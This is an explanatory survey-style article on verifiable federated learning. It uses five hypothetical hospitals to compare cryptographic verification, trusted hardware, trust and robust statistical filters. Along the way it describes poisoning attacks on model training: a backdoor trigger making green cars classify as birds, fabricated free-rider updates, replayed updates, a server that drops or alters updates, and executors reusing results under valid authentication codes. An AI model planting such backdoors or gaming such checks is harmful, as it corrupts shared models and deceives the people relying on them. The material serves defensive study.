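# Verifiable federated learning, and how it differs from trust and statistical filtering as a defence against poisoning

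## Federated learning, how participants can deviate, and the tools for checking them

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties keep to themselves. Each party, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends a server only the resulting change, called an update. The server combines the updates into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with mobile phones in mind. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) reports that Google has since used the method in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in iOS 13, and lists proposed uses in health records, drug discovery and reinsurance.

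In federated learning, each client keeps its data and trains on it locally. Only the client sees its records and its training run, so nobody else knows whether it did the work it reports. The clients also do not see how the server combined what they sent. One response is to trust the participants, and another is to filter out updates that look statistically unusual. A third is to make the federation verifiable, so that selected parties can check that every participant performed its task correctly.

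### One training round

A round starts when the server selects some clients and sends them the current model $w_t$ with a training program. Each client runs the program on its own data. The program is usually stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small batch of examples and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error on that batch. The clients send back their results, and the server aggregates them to update the shared model before starting the next round.

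The usual aggregation rule is the federated averaging of McMahan and colleagues. If client $k$ holds $n_k$ training examples and finishes its local training with parameters $w_{t+1}^k$, the new model is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad n = \sum_k n_k .$$

The same rule can be written in terms of the updates $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$ as $w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k (n_k/n)\,\Delta_k$. In practice the sums run over the clients that took part in the round. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) writes the equivalent step for gradients this way.

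Each client normally reports its own weight $n_k$. A hospital that overstates its record count gains influence over the model, and the server cannot count the records itself. Anyone who wants to check a client's update must also account for every step of its local training. A client that makes $E$ passes over its data in batches of size $B$ takes $E\,n_k/B$ steps. In one digit-recognition experiment by McMahan and colleagues, 600 examples, batches of 50 and 20 passes came to 240 steps. They chose to do more training locally because it cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

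Federations come in two broad kinds, cross-silo and cross-device. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are organisations such as hospitals or banks, typically 2 to 100 of them according to Avent and colleagues. Each client is identifiable and nearly always online, and most take part in every round. In the cross-device setting, the clients are phones or sensors, and there may be up to ten billion of them. The server picks 50 to 5,000 for each round, and at least 5 per cent of those are expected to drop out. Each device will probably take part at most once in a training task.

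The setting affects how much one dishonest client can achieve. One dishonest phone among thousands may hardly matter, but one dishonest hospital among five can shift the model a long way, round after round. The remedies also depend on the setting. Korneev and Ramon (2024), in *Sok*, a survey of verifiable cross-silo learning, point out that anonymity makes devices hard to penalise, whereas a known institution has a reputation to lose and can face liability for fraud. They grant that liability may reduce the need for technical countermeasures, but still want the calculations verified, evidently because liability deters only cheating that somebody can discover.

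### Five hospitals

A small cross-silo federation will serve as the running example. Hospitals A to E hold equally many records and train a model with a single parameter, so each update is one number. (Real updates are far longer: one of the small image models that McMahan and colleagues trained had 1,663,370 parameters.)

| Hospital | Submitted update | Update from honest training | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
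| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | Trained as specified |
| B | 1.0 | 1.0 | Trained as specified |
| C | 1.1 | 1.1 | Trained as specified |
| D | 1.0 | 0.2 | Never trained; made the number up |
| E | 4.0 | 4.0 | Trained as specified; treats a rare disease |

The average of the five submissions is 1.6, but it would have been 1.44 if D had trained. The honest hospital looks suspicious, while the dishonest one looks typical. Korneev and Ramon note more generally that an individual outlier may be rare but still valid.

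### How clients and servers deviate

A participant deviates when it departs in any way from the specification, which is the declared rules for data handling, local training, admission of updates and aggregation. The departure doesn't have to be harmful to count.

A client that poisons its data alters or selects the examples and then trains on them as instructed. Avent and colleagues describe an attacker who adds a small visual mark to pictures of green cars so that the model learns to associate the mark with birds. The attacker can later put the mark on any green car to have it misclassified. Hospital B could do something similar by relabelling scans. It would still carry out the training correctly, so its conduct would count as a deviation only under a rule about the data.

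In model poisoning, the client submits whatever update serves its purpose, without having to alter its training data. This gives an attacker at least as much power as data poisoning, since poisoned data also results in an altered update. Avent and colleagues conjecture that model poisoning is strictly more powerful. They cite work by Bhagoji and colleagues in which attackers controlling 10 per cent of the devices planted a backdoor (hidden misbehaviour on a few chosen inputs) despite anomaly detectors at the server.

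Other clients want the model without doing the work. Lin, Du and Liu (2019), in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*, first described how a client with no data has reason to fabricate updates if participants receive rewards or access to the final model. The crudest method is to return the received model unchanged, which amounts to an update of zero. Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020), in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, note that a server can catch this with simple countermeasures, and also study free-riders who disguise themselves with random changes. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes a subtler method, in which the client subtracts one earlier global model from another and submits the difference. This resembles a genuine update because it is made up of earlier genuine updates.

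Fraboni and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, training with free-riders still converges to the model of the fair participants. Hospital D is a free-rider of this sort, and the federation loses the information in D's records. If D had sent the same value, 1.0, in order to corrupt the model, it would be a model poisoner. Checking whether D ran the training does not require knowing its motive.

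A client can also resend an old update. Suppose A trained honestly in round 3 and submits the same number again in round 4. The number and any proof that came with it were genuine in round 3, so *SoK*, a 2026 survey of verifiable federated learning by Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues, requires evidence to include the round's identifier and the model from which that round started.

The server can also deviate. It can omit E and publish 1.0, which is the correct average of the other four. It can replace C's 1.1 with 3.1 and publish 2.0, or invent a sixth hospital with an update of 7.0 and publish 2.5. In each case the hospitals receive a model that looks like any other. The server can also send different models to different clients. *PRoVeFL* (2026), a protocol that splits the server's role among several machines, includes dropped updates, altered updates and incorrect global models in its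 threat model, and allows malicious clients to collude with a malicious server. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) notes that defences against malicious clients generally assume an honest aggregator, and that few works address malicious clients and a malicious aggregator together.

### Secure aggregation and the evidence it hides

A server that could read every update could at least compare them, but it often should not read them because updates leak data. In a model that predicts the next word on a phone keyboard, some parameters typically belong to a single word and change only if the user typed it. As Bonawitz and colleagues explain, the non-zero entries of an update therefore show which words the user recently typed.

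Their remedy, secure aggregation, gives the server the sum of the updates and nothing else about them. Every pair of clients $u<v$ agrees on a random mask $s_{u,v}$, which $u$ adds and $v$ subtracts. Client $u$ therefore sends

$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v>u} s_{u,v} - \sum_{v<u} s_{v,u} \pmod R,$$

where $x_u$ is its update as a whole number and $R$ exceeds any possible total. Each mask occurs once with a plus and once with a minus, so all of them vanish from the sum.

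The hospital example counts in tenths and uses $R = 100$. To keep the arithmetic short, only neighbours in a ring share masks: 37 between A and B, 62 between B and C, 15 between C and D, 88 between D and E, and 41 between A and E. Hospital A sends 9 + 37 + 41 = 87. The others send 35, 64, 83 and 11. These add up to 280, which is 80 modulo 100, so the total update is 8.0 and the average is 1.6. The later protocol SecAgg+ also saves work by limiting masks to some neighbours, but it chooses them at random. According to *DisAgg* (2026), this reduces total server overhead from order $N^2$ to order $N\log N$ for $N$ clients.

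If D goes offline before sending its 83, the remaining values give 97 instead of the correct 70, because the masks that the other clients share with D no longer cancel out. The clients prepare for this by secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces so that any sufficiently large group can rebuild it and a smaller group learns nothing. The remaining clients can then help the server reconstruct D's masks. But a dishonest server could receive D's 83, pretend that D had dropped out, collect the masks and uncover D's original value, 10. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore add a second, personal mask to every submission. The other clients will help remove either a client's pairwise masks or its personal one, but never both. Recovery is also slow. In tests with 1,000 clients and vectors of 100,000 entries, reported by Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) in *Practical Secure Aggregation for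 Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, the server needed about 5 seconds of computation without dropouts and nearly 7 minutes when 30 per cent of clients dropped out.

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates that statistical filters need to compare. In this example, the server sees the masked values 87, 35, 64, 83 and 11. The largest update has the smallest masked value, and the server cannot distinguish D's invented update from honest ones. A replayed update looks new because it arrives under fresh masks. If C doubled its contribution, the total would rise from 80 to 91, which would not look suspicious. According to the 2017 paper, the protocol does not check that inputs are well formed, so although the operator can notice an obviously absurd total and repeat the round with other clients, a client that doubles its real values may escape detection.

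The clients' protection still depends on how the server behaves. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021) showed that a server can defeat the masks by sending different models to different clients. It could give A to D models crafted so that their updates cancel one another, leaving E's 4.0 as the sum. The paper concluded that secure aggregation, as systems then combined it with federated learning, gave users no additional security against a malicious server.

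### Tools for checking what nobody may see

A checker in this position needs evidence about values it cannot see. The simplest tool is a cryptographic hash, a function that turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, 256 bits for the common SHA-256. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same fingerprint. If the five hospitals each hash the model they received and compare the results, they can detect whether the server sent E a different one. *Flamingo* (2023), a secure-aggregation protocol, can build this comparison into the masks. Each client mixes the hash of its model into the seed it uses to generate its masks, so the masks cancel only if everyone received the same model.

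A hash doesn't hide a small number well, because anyone could hash 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on until the result matched D's. A commitment prevents this by mixing in a random value. It must be hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about the number, and binding, meaning that if D commits to 1.0, it cannot later open the commitment as a different number.

Some commitments are additive, meaning that the product of two commitments is a commitment to the sum of their values, $C(a)\cdot C(b)=C(a+b)$. In one construction, the commitment to $x$ with randomness $r$ is $g^x h^r$, where $g$ and $h$ are fixed public elements of a suitable group. The product of the five hospitals' commitments is then $g^{80}h^{R}$, where $R$ is the sum of their random values. Anyone given $R$ can check the server's announced total of 80 against this product without seeing any individual update. If the server left out E's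 update and announced 40, the check would fail.

A Merkle tree lets a participant commit to a long list with one hash. If hospital A has four patient records, it hashes each record, hashes the results in pairs, and hashes the two pair hashes together to get the root, which it publishes. To show later that the third record was on the list, A supplies that record, the hash of the fourth, and the hash of the first pair. The checker recomputes the root from these and compares it with the published one. With about a million records, the proof needs only 20 hashes. If the records are guessable, A must add randomness to each before hashing, for the same reason as above.

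Opening a commitment reveals the hidden value. A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement about the value is true without revealing the value. Korneev and Ramon list three properties such a proof must have. Completeness means that an honest prover convinces an honest verifier of a true statement. Soundness means that the verifier accepts a false statement with at most negligible probability. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns only that the statement is true.

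In the Schnorr proof, a classic example, hospital A has published $y = g^x$ and wants to show that it knows $x$. It picks a random $k$ and sends $t = g^k$. The verifier replies with a random challenge $c$, A returns $s = k + cx$, and the verifier checks that $g^s = t\,y^c$. The random $k$ hides $x$. Anyone who could answer two different challenges for the same $t$ could calculate $x$ from the answers, so someone who doesn't know $x$ would have to guess $c$ before sending $t$. Replacing the verifier's challenge with a hash of the earlier messages turns the exchange into a single message that others can check later.

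General proof systems extend this to arbitrary computations, but what they guarantee depends on the statement being proved. D and E could both prove that their hidden updates lie between 0 and 5. D could not prove that its 1.0 came from running the specified training on its committed records, because that training gives 0.2. Avent and colleagues report proofs of a few hundred bytes that take milliseconds to verify. Most of the computation falls on the prover, and some of the most compact systems are sound only if the secrets from a setup phase stay hidden.

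In multi-party computation, several parties compute a function of data that none of them can see in full. Hospital E might split its 40 into 73, 92 and 75, which add up to 40 modulo 100, and give one piece to each of three independently run machines. The other hospitals do the same. Each machine adds the pieces it holds, and the three subtotals add up to 80, again modulo 100. Secure aggregation is a special case of multi-party computation. In principle the technique works for any function, even with malicious participants, but general-purpose protocols are often too slow to use. The guarantees also depend on who runs the machines. *PRoVeFL*, for instance, assumes that at least one server is honest.

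Trusted hardware replaces much of the mathematics with confidence in a manufacturer. A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to read or alter. In the attestation process that Rizzini and colleagues describe, the hardware hashes the code, configuration and initial state into a measurement, then signs the measurement together with a fresh random number from the verifier. Suppose hospital A sends the random number 7291 to a server that is supposed to run the agreed averaging program. A checks the signature, looks for 7291 so that the server cannot reuse an earlier signed measurement, and compares the measurement with that of the published program. Attacks on the hardware can undermine these checks, and researchers keep finding such attacks. Even on flawless hardware, the signature authenticates the program and its starting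 state, not the data participants submit, so if D submits its invented 1.0, the attested program will correctly include it in the average.

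## What "verifiable" means: the claim, the checker and the evidence

With an attested server, the five hospitals can check the averaging but not hospital D's training. Researchers have published at least three definitions of "verifiable", and whether such a federation qualifies depends on which one is used.

### From one party's proof to everyone's work

In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Kairouz, Avent and colleagues describe verifiability as one party's ability to prove to another that it processed its data as intended, without revealing the data. They say that in federated learning the server can use it to prove to the clients that it summed their inputs, shuffled their messages or added the promised noise, and the clients can use it to prove to the server that they followed the protocol, for instance that an input lies in the permitted range.

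Zhang and Yu, in *Towards Verifiable Federated Learning* (2022), found this definition too narrow because it assumes a central server. Some federations replace the server with a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, and let selected participants called workers do the aggregation. The data owners then have to prove to the workers that they did their part correctly, and a worker who publishes an aggregate has to do the same for the other workers. Zhang and Yu therefore define verifiability as the ability of any party to prove to the others that it did its intended task correctly and without deviation. Their definition omits the secrecy condition. A hospital could satisfy it by handing over all its records, so anyone who adopts it needs to state confidentiality as a separate requirement.

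Korneev and Ramon define verifiability as a property of the whole federation rather than an ability of one party. In the 2024 preprint of their survey, published in 2025 as *A Survey on Verifiable Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, federated learning is verifiable if selected parties can check that "the tasks of all participants are correctly performed without deviation".

If B alone can prove that it trained, B meets Zhang and Yu's definition, but the federation does not meet Korneev and Ramon's, because D can still submit 1.0 unchallenged and the average is still 1.6 instead of 1.44. To meet Korneev and Ramon's definition, the federation has to make proof a condition of taking part, for the server as well as the hospitals. The method must then need little enough computation for the participant with the weakest computers to run it. Korneev and Ramon's wording does not specify how the checking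 happens, so a verifier may receive a proof or repeat the work itself.

### The definition phrase by phrase

"Selected parties" means that somebody has to choose the verifiers, and one choice rarely suits every task. The server may be well placed to check the hospitals, but the hospitals gain little if only the server can check its own work.

The verifier must be able to check a claim, but may do so later or only occasionally. Kairouz and colleagues raise the idea of a "trusted-but-verified" server. Such a server could still publish 2.0 instead of 1.6, but it would very probably get caught, and the organisation behind it would face reputational, financial or legal consequences. The probability of getting caught depends on the method. With a sound cryptographic proof, the chance that a false statement passes is negligible. A verifier who re-runs one training step in ten, chosen at random,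 will miss a single falsified step nine times out of ten.

The tasks "of all participants" include the aggregation, whoever performs it. Hardly any system meets this standard, and Korneev and Ramon required only that a protocol verify at least part of the computation to be included in their survey. Of the 20 approaches their preprint compares, 17 appear in its comparison of aggregation checks and 4 in its comparison of checks on local training. Only PVD-FL, a design without a server, appears in both. The other three that check training rely on a blockchain, where every node typically repeats the aggregation.

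Under the phrase "correctly performed without deviation", participants are judged only by whether they followed the specification. If D had made up a number that happened to be 0.2, the model would be the same as under honest training, but D would still have deviated. Hospital E has not deviated, even though it pulls the average further than anyone else, because it followed the specification.

Korneev and Ramon leave out protocols that check only identity, ownership or provenance (where data came from), since these do not check any of the computation. A digital signature can show that the 1.0 came from D, but not how D arrived at it. They also leave out methods that look for anomalies in the distribution of submitted values. They grant that such methods stop some attacks, but the methods can't establish whether an individual computation was correct, and how well they work depends on the domain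 and the attacker's strength.

Zhang and Yu include much of what Korneev and Ramon exclude. Their survey covers identity checks, records of data versions, reputation scores, and contracts that tie payment to data quality. It also covers BlockFL, a blockchain system in which workers compare the number of examples a device claims to hold with the time it took to return an update. This is meant to catch devices that skipped the training, but such a device could presumably pass the test by waiting before it replies. A paper with "verifiable" in its title therefore may not describe a system in which anyone checks a computation.

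### Writing a specification that somebody can fail

To apply the definition, a builder has to write the specification, name the verifiers, list the claims they will check, and tie each piece of evidence to its round. Rizzini and colleagues' 2026 survey provides a model for all of this. Its specification fixes the model's architecture and starting parameters, the local training rule (loss function, optimiser, number of passes and other settings), the conditions for admitting an update, the aggregation rule and any privacy mechanism.

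In this model, a claim is a yes-or-no statement about the public record of the training, and evidence is whatever convinces a verifier that the answer is yes. If the specification is loose, the answer is yes no matter what the participants do. If D is told to train "for a suitable number of steps", it can take no steps, return an update of zero and still prove full compliance. A server told to average "all plausible updates" can leave out E and still comply.

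A less obvious gap comes from the random noise that many federations ask clients to add to their updates so that nobody can work back to individual records. If the specification lets each hospital choose its own noise, D can train as specified and get 0.2, then add "noise" of 0.8 and submit 1.0 without breaking any rule. Rizzini and colleagues warn that clients with this freedom can inject arbitrary values. One remedy is to make each client commit to its random seed in advance. Another is a verifiable random function, which produces a random-looking number together with a proof that the client did not pick it. The randomness in training needs the same care, because a client that may choose its own seed can train a hundred times and submit the result it likes best.

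*SoK: When FL Clients Cannot Train* (Alkharsh, Abadi and colleagues, 2026) lists further points that a training policy may need to settle: the number format, the tolerance for numerical differences, the rules for batches, the stopping conditions and the treatment of retries. The tolerance can be too strict or too loose. With no tolerance, an honest hospital may fail the check because its processor rounds differently from the verifier's. With a tolerance of 1.0, D passes without training, since its submission is only 0.8 away from the correct value.

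Some systems deliberately prove a weaker statement because doing so takes fewer resources. ACORN, a secure-aggregation protocol, has each client prove that its hidden update lies within set bounds. VerifBFL, a blockchain system, has clients prove that their models reach a given accuracy. Rizzini and colleagues class both as checks on proxies for training. Such a check may well be worth having, provided the specification and the advertised claim are limited to what it proves.

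### Who checks, and when

The verifier may be the server, the clients, an outside auditor or the public. Rizzini and colleagues separate evidence that anyone can check from evidence for a designated verifier, who needs a particular key or has to accept a particular authority. They place hardware attestation in the second category. The verifier of an attestation must trust the manufacturer's keys and often depends on services that the manufacturer runs, which is a problem for an audit years later if the certificates have changed. Someone must also review the code, because the attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it implements the agreed training.

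They also use this distinction to decide which systems to include in their survey. VerifyNet, an early system for checking a server's sum, appears in Korneev and Ramon's comparison but not in this survey. Its check needs secret values that a trusted authority gives the participants at the start. A regulator without those values cannot check the sum, even with the complete record. This may not matter to five hospitals that only want to settle disputes among themselves. But if a regulator or an insurer may ask questions later, the hospitals need evidence that outsiders can check, and somebody has to store it.

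Verification can happen during training or afterwards. In online verification, the check is a step of the protocol, and an update that fails never enters the model. If the server checks the training evidence before averaging, it rejects D and publishes the mean of the other four, 1.75. (It can't recover 1.44, because that would require the honest update D never computed.) In ex post verification, somebody checks the stored record afterwards. If an auditor finds D's deviation after fifty rounds, the model has been building on D's number ever since, and the hospitals must decide whether to go back and retrain. The advantage is that a slow, thorough audit doesn't hold up training. VerifiableFL, a hardware-based system by Guo and colleagues, uses ex post verification. Its auditor reconstructs a graph showing which task passed data to which, and looks for dropped updates, skipped noise steps and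 datasets that changed between rounds.

### Tying evidence to its round

An auditor can only check what somebody recorded. Rizzini and colleagues model the record as a transcript to which entries can be added but never altered:

$$\mathrm{Tr} = (\mathrm{Setup}, \mathrm{Round}_1, \dots, \mathrm{Round}_T), \qquad \mathrm{Round}_t = (\mathrm{tag}_t, \mathrm{Sub}_t, \mathrm{Adm}_t, \mathrm{Agg}_t, \mathrm{Fin}_t).$$

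The transcript's setup entry holds the public parameters, the specification and the starting model. Each round has an identifier ($\mathrm{tag}_t$), the clients' submissions ($\mathrm{Sub}_t$), the list of clients the server admitted ($\mathrm{Adm}_t$), the aggregate with its weights ($\mathrm{Agg}_t$) and the new model ($\mathrm{Fin}_t$). A submission consists of the client's identity, a handle to its update, and details such as its record count. The handle can be the update itself, a commitment to it or an encrypted version, so a public transcript doesn't have to reveal private values. Any log whose entries participants can authenticate, such as a blockchain, can hold the transcript.

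For the five hospitals in round 4, the transcript would contain the tag "4", five commitments with equal weights, the admitted set {A, B, C, D, E}, an aggregate of 1.6 and the resulting model. Each piece of evidence must refer to the context of its round, which Rizzini and colleagues define as

$$\mathrm{ctx}_t = (\mathrm{pp}, \mathrm{Spec}, \mathrm{ckpt}_{t-1}, \mathrm{tag}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{pp}$ stands for the public parameters and $\mathrm{ckpt}_{t-1}$ for the model from which the round started. A's proof from round 3 therefore fails in round 4.

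The party that runs the check should also write the statement being checked. If the server could write it, the server could give a valid proof about clients A, B, C and D that leaves out client E. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, clients authenticate their commitments along with the session and round details, and the verifier builds the statement from the complete final set of submissions. To get a wrong total accepted, the server would have to forge a client's authentication, open a commitment to a second value or defeat the proof system.

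### Seven claims about a round

Rizzini and colleagues identify seven claims a verifier might check, four about clients and three about the server. The table shows how each claim could fail in the hospital example and how many of the 13 systems they surveyed address it.

| Claim | What it establishes | A case that fails it | Systems (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data binding | The client's submission rests on the dataset it registered | B registers its scans, then relabels them | 2 |
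| Training correctness | The update results from the specified training, starting from the previous model | D submits 1.0 without training | 6 |
| Admissibility | The update meets the conditions for entry | E submits 4.0 where the limit is 3 | 5 |
| Uniqueness | The evidence belongs to this round | A resends its update and proof from round 3 | 1 |
| Correct admission set | The server admitted exactly the submissions that passed | The server omits E and publishes 1.0 | 2 |
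| Correct aggregation | The new model follows from the admitted updates by the stated rule | The server turns C's 1.1 into 3.1 and publishes 2.0 | 10 |
| Non-equivocation | Everybody sees the same result | The server sends A and E different models | 3 |

Training correctness is the only client claim that connects the update to both the previous model and the data, but it still needs data binding. Without data binding, D could invent a set of records that yields 1.0, train on them exactly as specified and prove that it had done so. Data binding alone is not enough either, since D could register its real records and never use them. Together, the two claims establish that the update came from the specified training on the registered data. They do not establish that the data is true, so B could relabel its scans before registering them and still pass both.

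Whether correct training implies an admissible update depends on the specification. If the limit of 3 is a separate condition for entry, E trains correctly but fails it. If the training rule requires hospitals to reduce any result above 3 to 3, E's correct submission is 3.0, and a proof of correct training also covers the limit. An admissible update never implies correct training, because anyone can make up a number below 3. Data binding and admissibility are independent. Uniqueness can be combined with any of the other client claims, since it concerns the link between the evidence and the round.

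The average of A, B, C and D is 1.0, so a server that omits E can prove that it aggregated correctly and still fail the claim about the admission set. The two claims merge only if the aggregation proof repeats the check on every client's evidence. The server must also show every client the same transcript, a requirement called non-equivocation. Otherwise, it could show A a transcript in which E never submitted anything, and show E a complete one. Each transcript would be internally consistent, and the hospitals could detect the difference only through a log that both of them read.

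Proofs of client claims and proofs of server claims protect against different failures. Even if all five clients prove that they trained correctly, the server can still combine their updates wrongly. A proof of aggregation guarantees that 1.6 is the correct average of the five unchecked updates, but it does not detect that D made one of them up.

None of the seven claims covers membership. A server that invents a sixth hospital fails the admission claim only if the verifier knows there are five. Every claim can hold if the server's operator can enrol the sixth hospital properly and train its model on fabricated records. This is a Sybil attack, in which one attacker takes part under many identities. Rizzini and colleagues found that none of the 13 systems fully resolves the problem. Five hospitals can solve it with a signed list of members, but a federation of anonymous phones needs another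 way to make multiple enrolment harder, such as requiring a deposit or attested devices.

### How far existing systems get

Ten of the 13 systems address correct aggregation, while six address training. Rizzini and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the computation needed to prove a full training run. That reason does not apply to the other claims, which few systems cover even though they are easier to implement. On the survey's scale of ease of implementation, where 5 is easiest, training correctness scores 1, data binding 4, the correct admission set 4.5, and uniqueness and non-equivocation both 5. Rizzini and colleagues assigned these scores by judgement, but their reasoning is straightforward. Data binding takes a one-time commitment, for example, and uniqueness mostly means including the round's context in evidence the client already produces.

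The coverage counts are best read as minimums, because they match the systems for which the survey lists overhead figures under each claim. For example, Li and colleagues' system, in which the server re-runs part of the training, also makes each client commit to its dataset beforehand, but it isn't one of the two systems counted under data binding. Sentinel, which uses trusted hardware to record how clients train, issues a new challenge each round. Rizzini and colleagues say it detects duplicate submissions but do not count it under uniqueness.

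Six of the 13 systems make claims about both the clients and the server, which is the minimum that Korneev and Ramon's definition would require. VerifiableFL is the only one with figures for all seven claims, but it depends on a new kind of execution environment, the "exclave". Rizzini and colleagues report that no commodity hardware exists for exclaves and conclude that no comprehensive solution is available yet.

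### Whom the check assumes to be honest

Every guarantee also depends on a threat model, the assumption about how participants may misbehave. Korneev and Ramon use four categories:

- An honest party follows the protocol, and the others trust it with private information.
- An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol too, but may study the messages it receives to learn about the others' data.
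- A forger may substitute false data but otherwise follows the protocol.
- A malicious party may do anything.

A server that changes C's 1.1 to 3.1 and otherwise behaves as expected is a forger. A malicious server might also fake a drop-out to unmask D's update. Korneev and Ramon record real drop-outs separately, because a client can lose its connection without intending to cheat.

Of the 17 approaches in Korneev and Ramon's comparison of aggregation checks, 15 involve a server or blockchain nodes in that role. All 15 guard against forging, but none guards against a fully malicious server. Fourteen of the 17 assume that the clients follow the protocol. Korneev and Ramon assigned many of these labels themselves, where a paper did not state its threat model. Zhang and Yu had noticed the same pattern in 2022. Work on checking either the server or the clients commonly assumed that the other side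 was honest-but-curious.

Combining a server check from one paper with a client check from another may not provide both guarantees, because the check on the server may work only if the clients are honest, and vice versa. Collusion between the server and clients can defeat both checks.

Surveys can label the same system's clients differently. Korneev and Ramon list the clients of Federify, a blockchain system that proves the training of a simple statistical classifier, as forging, while Rizzini and colleagues list them as Byzantine, meaning that they may deviate arbitrarily from the protocol. A reader who needs to know what Federify withstands therefore has to check the assumptions in its security argument.

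### Valid messages without the work

Authentication takes less effort than any other evidence a participant can attach to a message, but it is easy to overrate. Alkharsh and colleagues tested how useful this evidence is when a client cannot do its own training. A wearable sensor may lack the memory or computing power, so its owner delegates some or all of the training to another machine, called the executor. The result still counts as the owner's update.

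Alkharsh and colleagues first examined 29 delegated systems, 10 that hand over all the training and 19 that hand over part of it. Among other things, they asked whether a system ties the result to the current task, whether it gives assurance that the executor did the prescribed work, and whether the outcome of a check affects admission. Only one system, WW-FL, fully supported all three. Three others tied the result to the task and let the check affect admission, but gave no assurance about the work. VerifyVFL could verify the work, but not that the result belonged to the current round. Alkharsh and colleagues conclude that assurance about one link in the chain from owner to admitted update does not carry over to the next.

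Their experiment trained a small neural network to recognise 12 physical activities from motion sensors. The owner's device, a Raspberry Pi 4 single-board computer, kept the first and last layers and the activity labels, while a workstation computed the layers in between and returned its results. The workstation attached an HMAC to each response. An HMAC is a short code computed from a message and a secret key, and nobody without the key can feasibly produce it. The code covered the message's content, task, round, batch, model state and sequence number.

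In the first test, an attacker without the key altered messages, replayed old ones or moved them into the wrong context. The Pi rejected all 24 attempts. In 180 further trials, the workstation, which held the key, did only part of the computation, reused old results, reversed the sign of the gradients or substituted other values. The Pi accepted all 180. Reusing old results cut the workstation's active computing time by a median of 56.4 per cent.

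This outcome follows from the design of an HMAC, which lets anyone who holds the key authenticate any content. The experiment is also small, with one modest network on five machines, and it did not test zero-knowledge proofs or trusted hardware as alternatives. But it does show how a check can meet the wording of the uniqueness claim without achieving its purpose, because each reused result arrived in a new message with the correct round number and a valid code. Hospital A could do the same by signing its 0.9 from round 3 as its update for round 4. The round number helps only if it is part of evidence about the computation, such as a proof that training from round 4's starting model gives 0.9.

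For deterministic training, where the same inputs always give the same output, Alkharsh and colleagues suggest a simpler check. The owner gives the same job to several independent executors and accepts the result only if their answers match. This works as long as at least one executor is honest and all of them use identical inputs under identical conditions. The owner pays for the computation more than once and may have to expose its data to more parties.

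## What statistical filters and trust can and cannot show

Comparing the answers of several executors works because they all run the same job on the same inputs. The five hospitals train on different records, so even honest updates differ, and a server that compares them must decide how much difference to tolerate. With statistical filters, the server uses a fixed rule to decide this. Trust-based defences rely on what the federation knows about the sender, or on what the sender stands to lose. Because neither approach examines the computation, both are far easier to run than a proof of training, and in some federations one of them is enough.

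### How the filters work

One client can move a plain average by any amount. Hospital D could move the five-hospital average to 100 by submitting 493. Filters, also called robust aggregation rules, limit that influence. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) describes three common ones.

The coordinate-wise median takes each model parameter separately, sorts the clients' values for it and keeps the middle one. The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter. It drops the $k$ largest and the $k$ smallest values and averages the other $n-2k$, where $k$ should be at least the number of attackers. Krum looks at whole updates. If the server expects at most $f$ attackers among $n$ clients, Krum gives client $i$ the score

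$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $x_i$. The server then uses the single update with the lowest score and ignores the rest.

Norm clipping keeps long updates but shortens them to a limit $C$. The rule is $\mathrm{clip}(x) = x\cdot\min(1,\, C/\lVert x\rVert)$, which leaves an update's direction unchanged. Centred clipping, a variant, measures length from an estimate of the average instead of from zero.

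For the hospitals, Krum with $f=1$ scores each update by summing the squared distances to its two nearest updates. B and D submitted the same number and each lie 0.1 from A and from C, so both score 0.01. A and C score 0.02, and E scores 17.41. B and D tie for the lowest score, so the server may adopt D's invented number as the whole federation's update.

| Rule | Result with D's invented 1.0 | Result if D had trained and sent 0.2 |
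|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 1.60 | 1.44 |
| Median | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trimmed mean, one dropped at each end | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Krum, one attacker expected | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean after clipping at 2 | 1.20 | 1.04 |

The median and the trimmed mean discard E's value of 4.0, which comes from real patients, and keep the value D made up. Clipping halves E's contribution but doesn't change D's. The unfiltered result, 1.60, is the closest to the 1.44 that faithful execution would produce.

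The filters limit the damage any one client can do, as intended. When D invents a number instead of training, the median doesn't move at all. Even if D had sent 493, the median would have been only 1.1. But the filters get this stability by ignoring unusual values, and how common a value is doesn't show how the client obtained it. They would also have dropped D's honest 0.2.

### What the guarantees assume

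Researchers usually state a filter's guarantee as a limit on its distance from the average of the honest clients. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, use a definition that covers several earlier ones. A rule $R$ withstands $f$ attackers with coefficient $\kappa$ if, for every set $S$ of $n-f$ clients with average $\bar{x}_S$,

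$$\lVert R(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar{x}_S\rVert^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i-\bar{x}_S\rVert^2 .$$

The inequality must hold for every $S$ because the server does not know which clients are honest. Its right-hand side is $\kappa$ times the spread of the updates in $S$, so the guarantee is useful only if honest clients send similar updates. The attackers must also make up less than half of the clients. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) notes that the problem otherwise has no solution.

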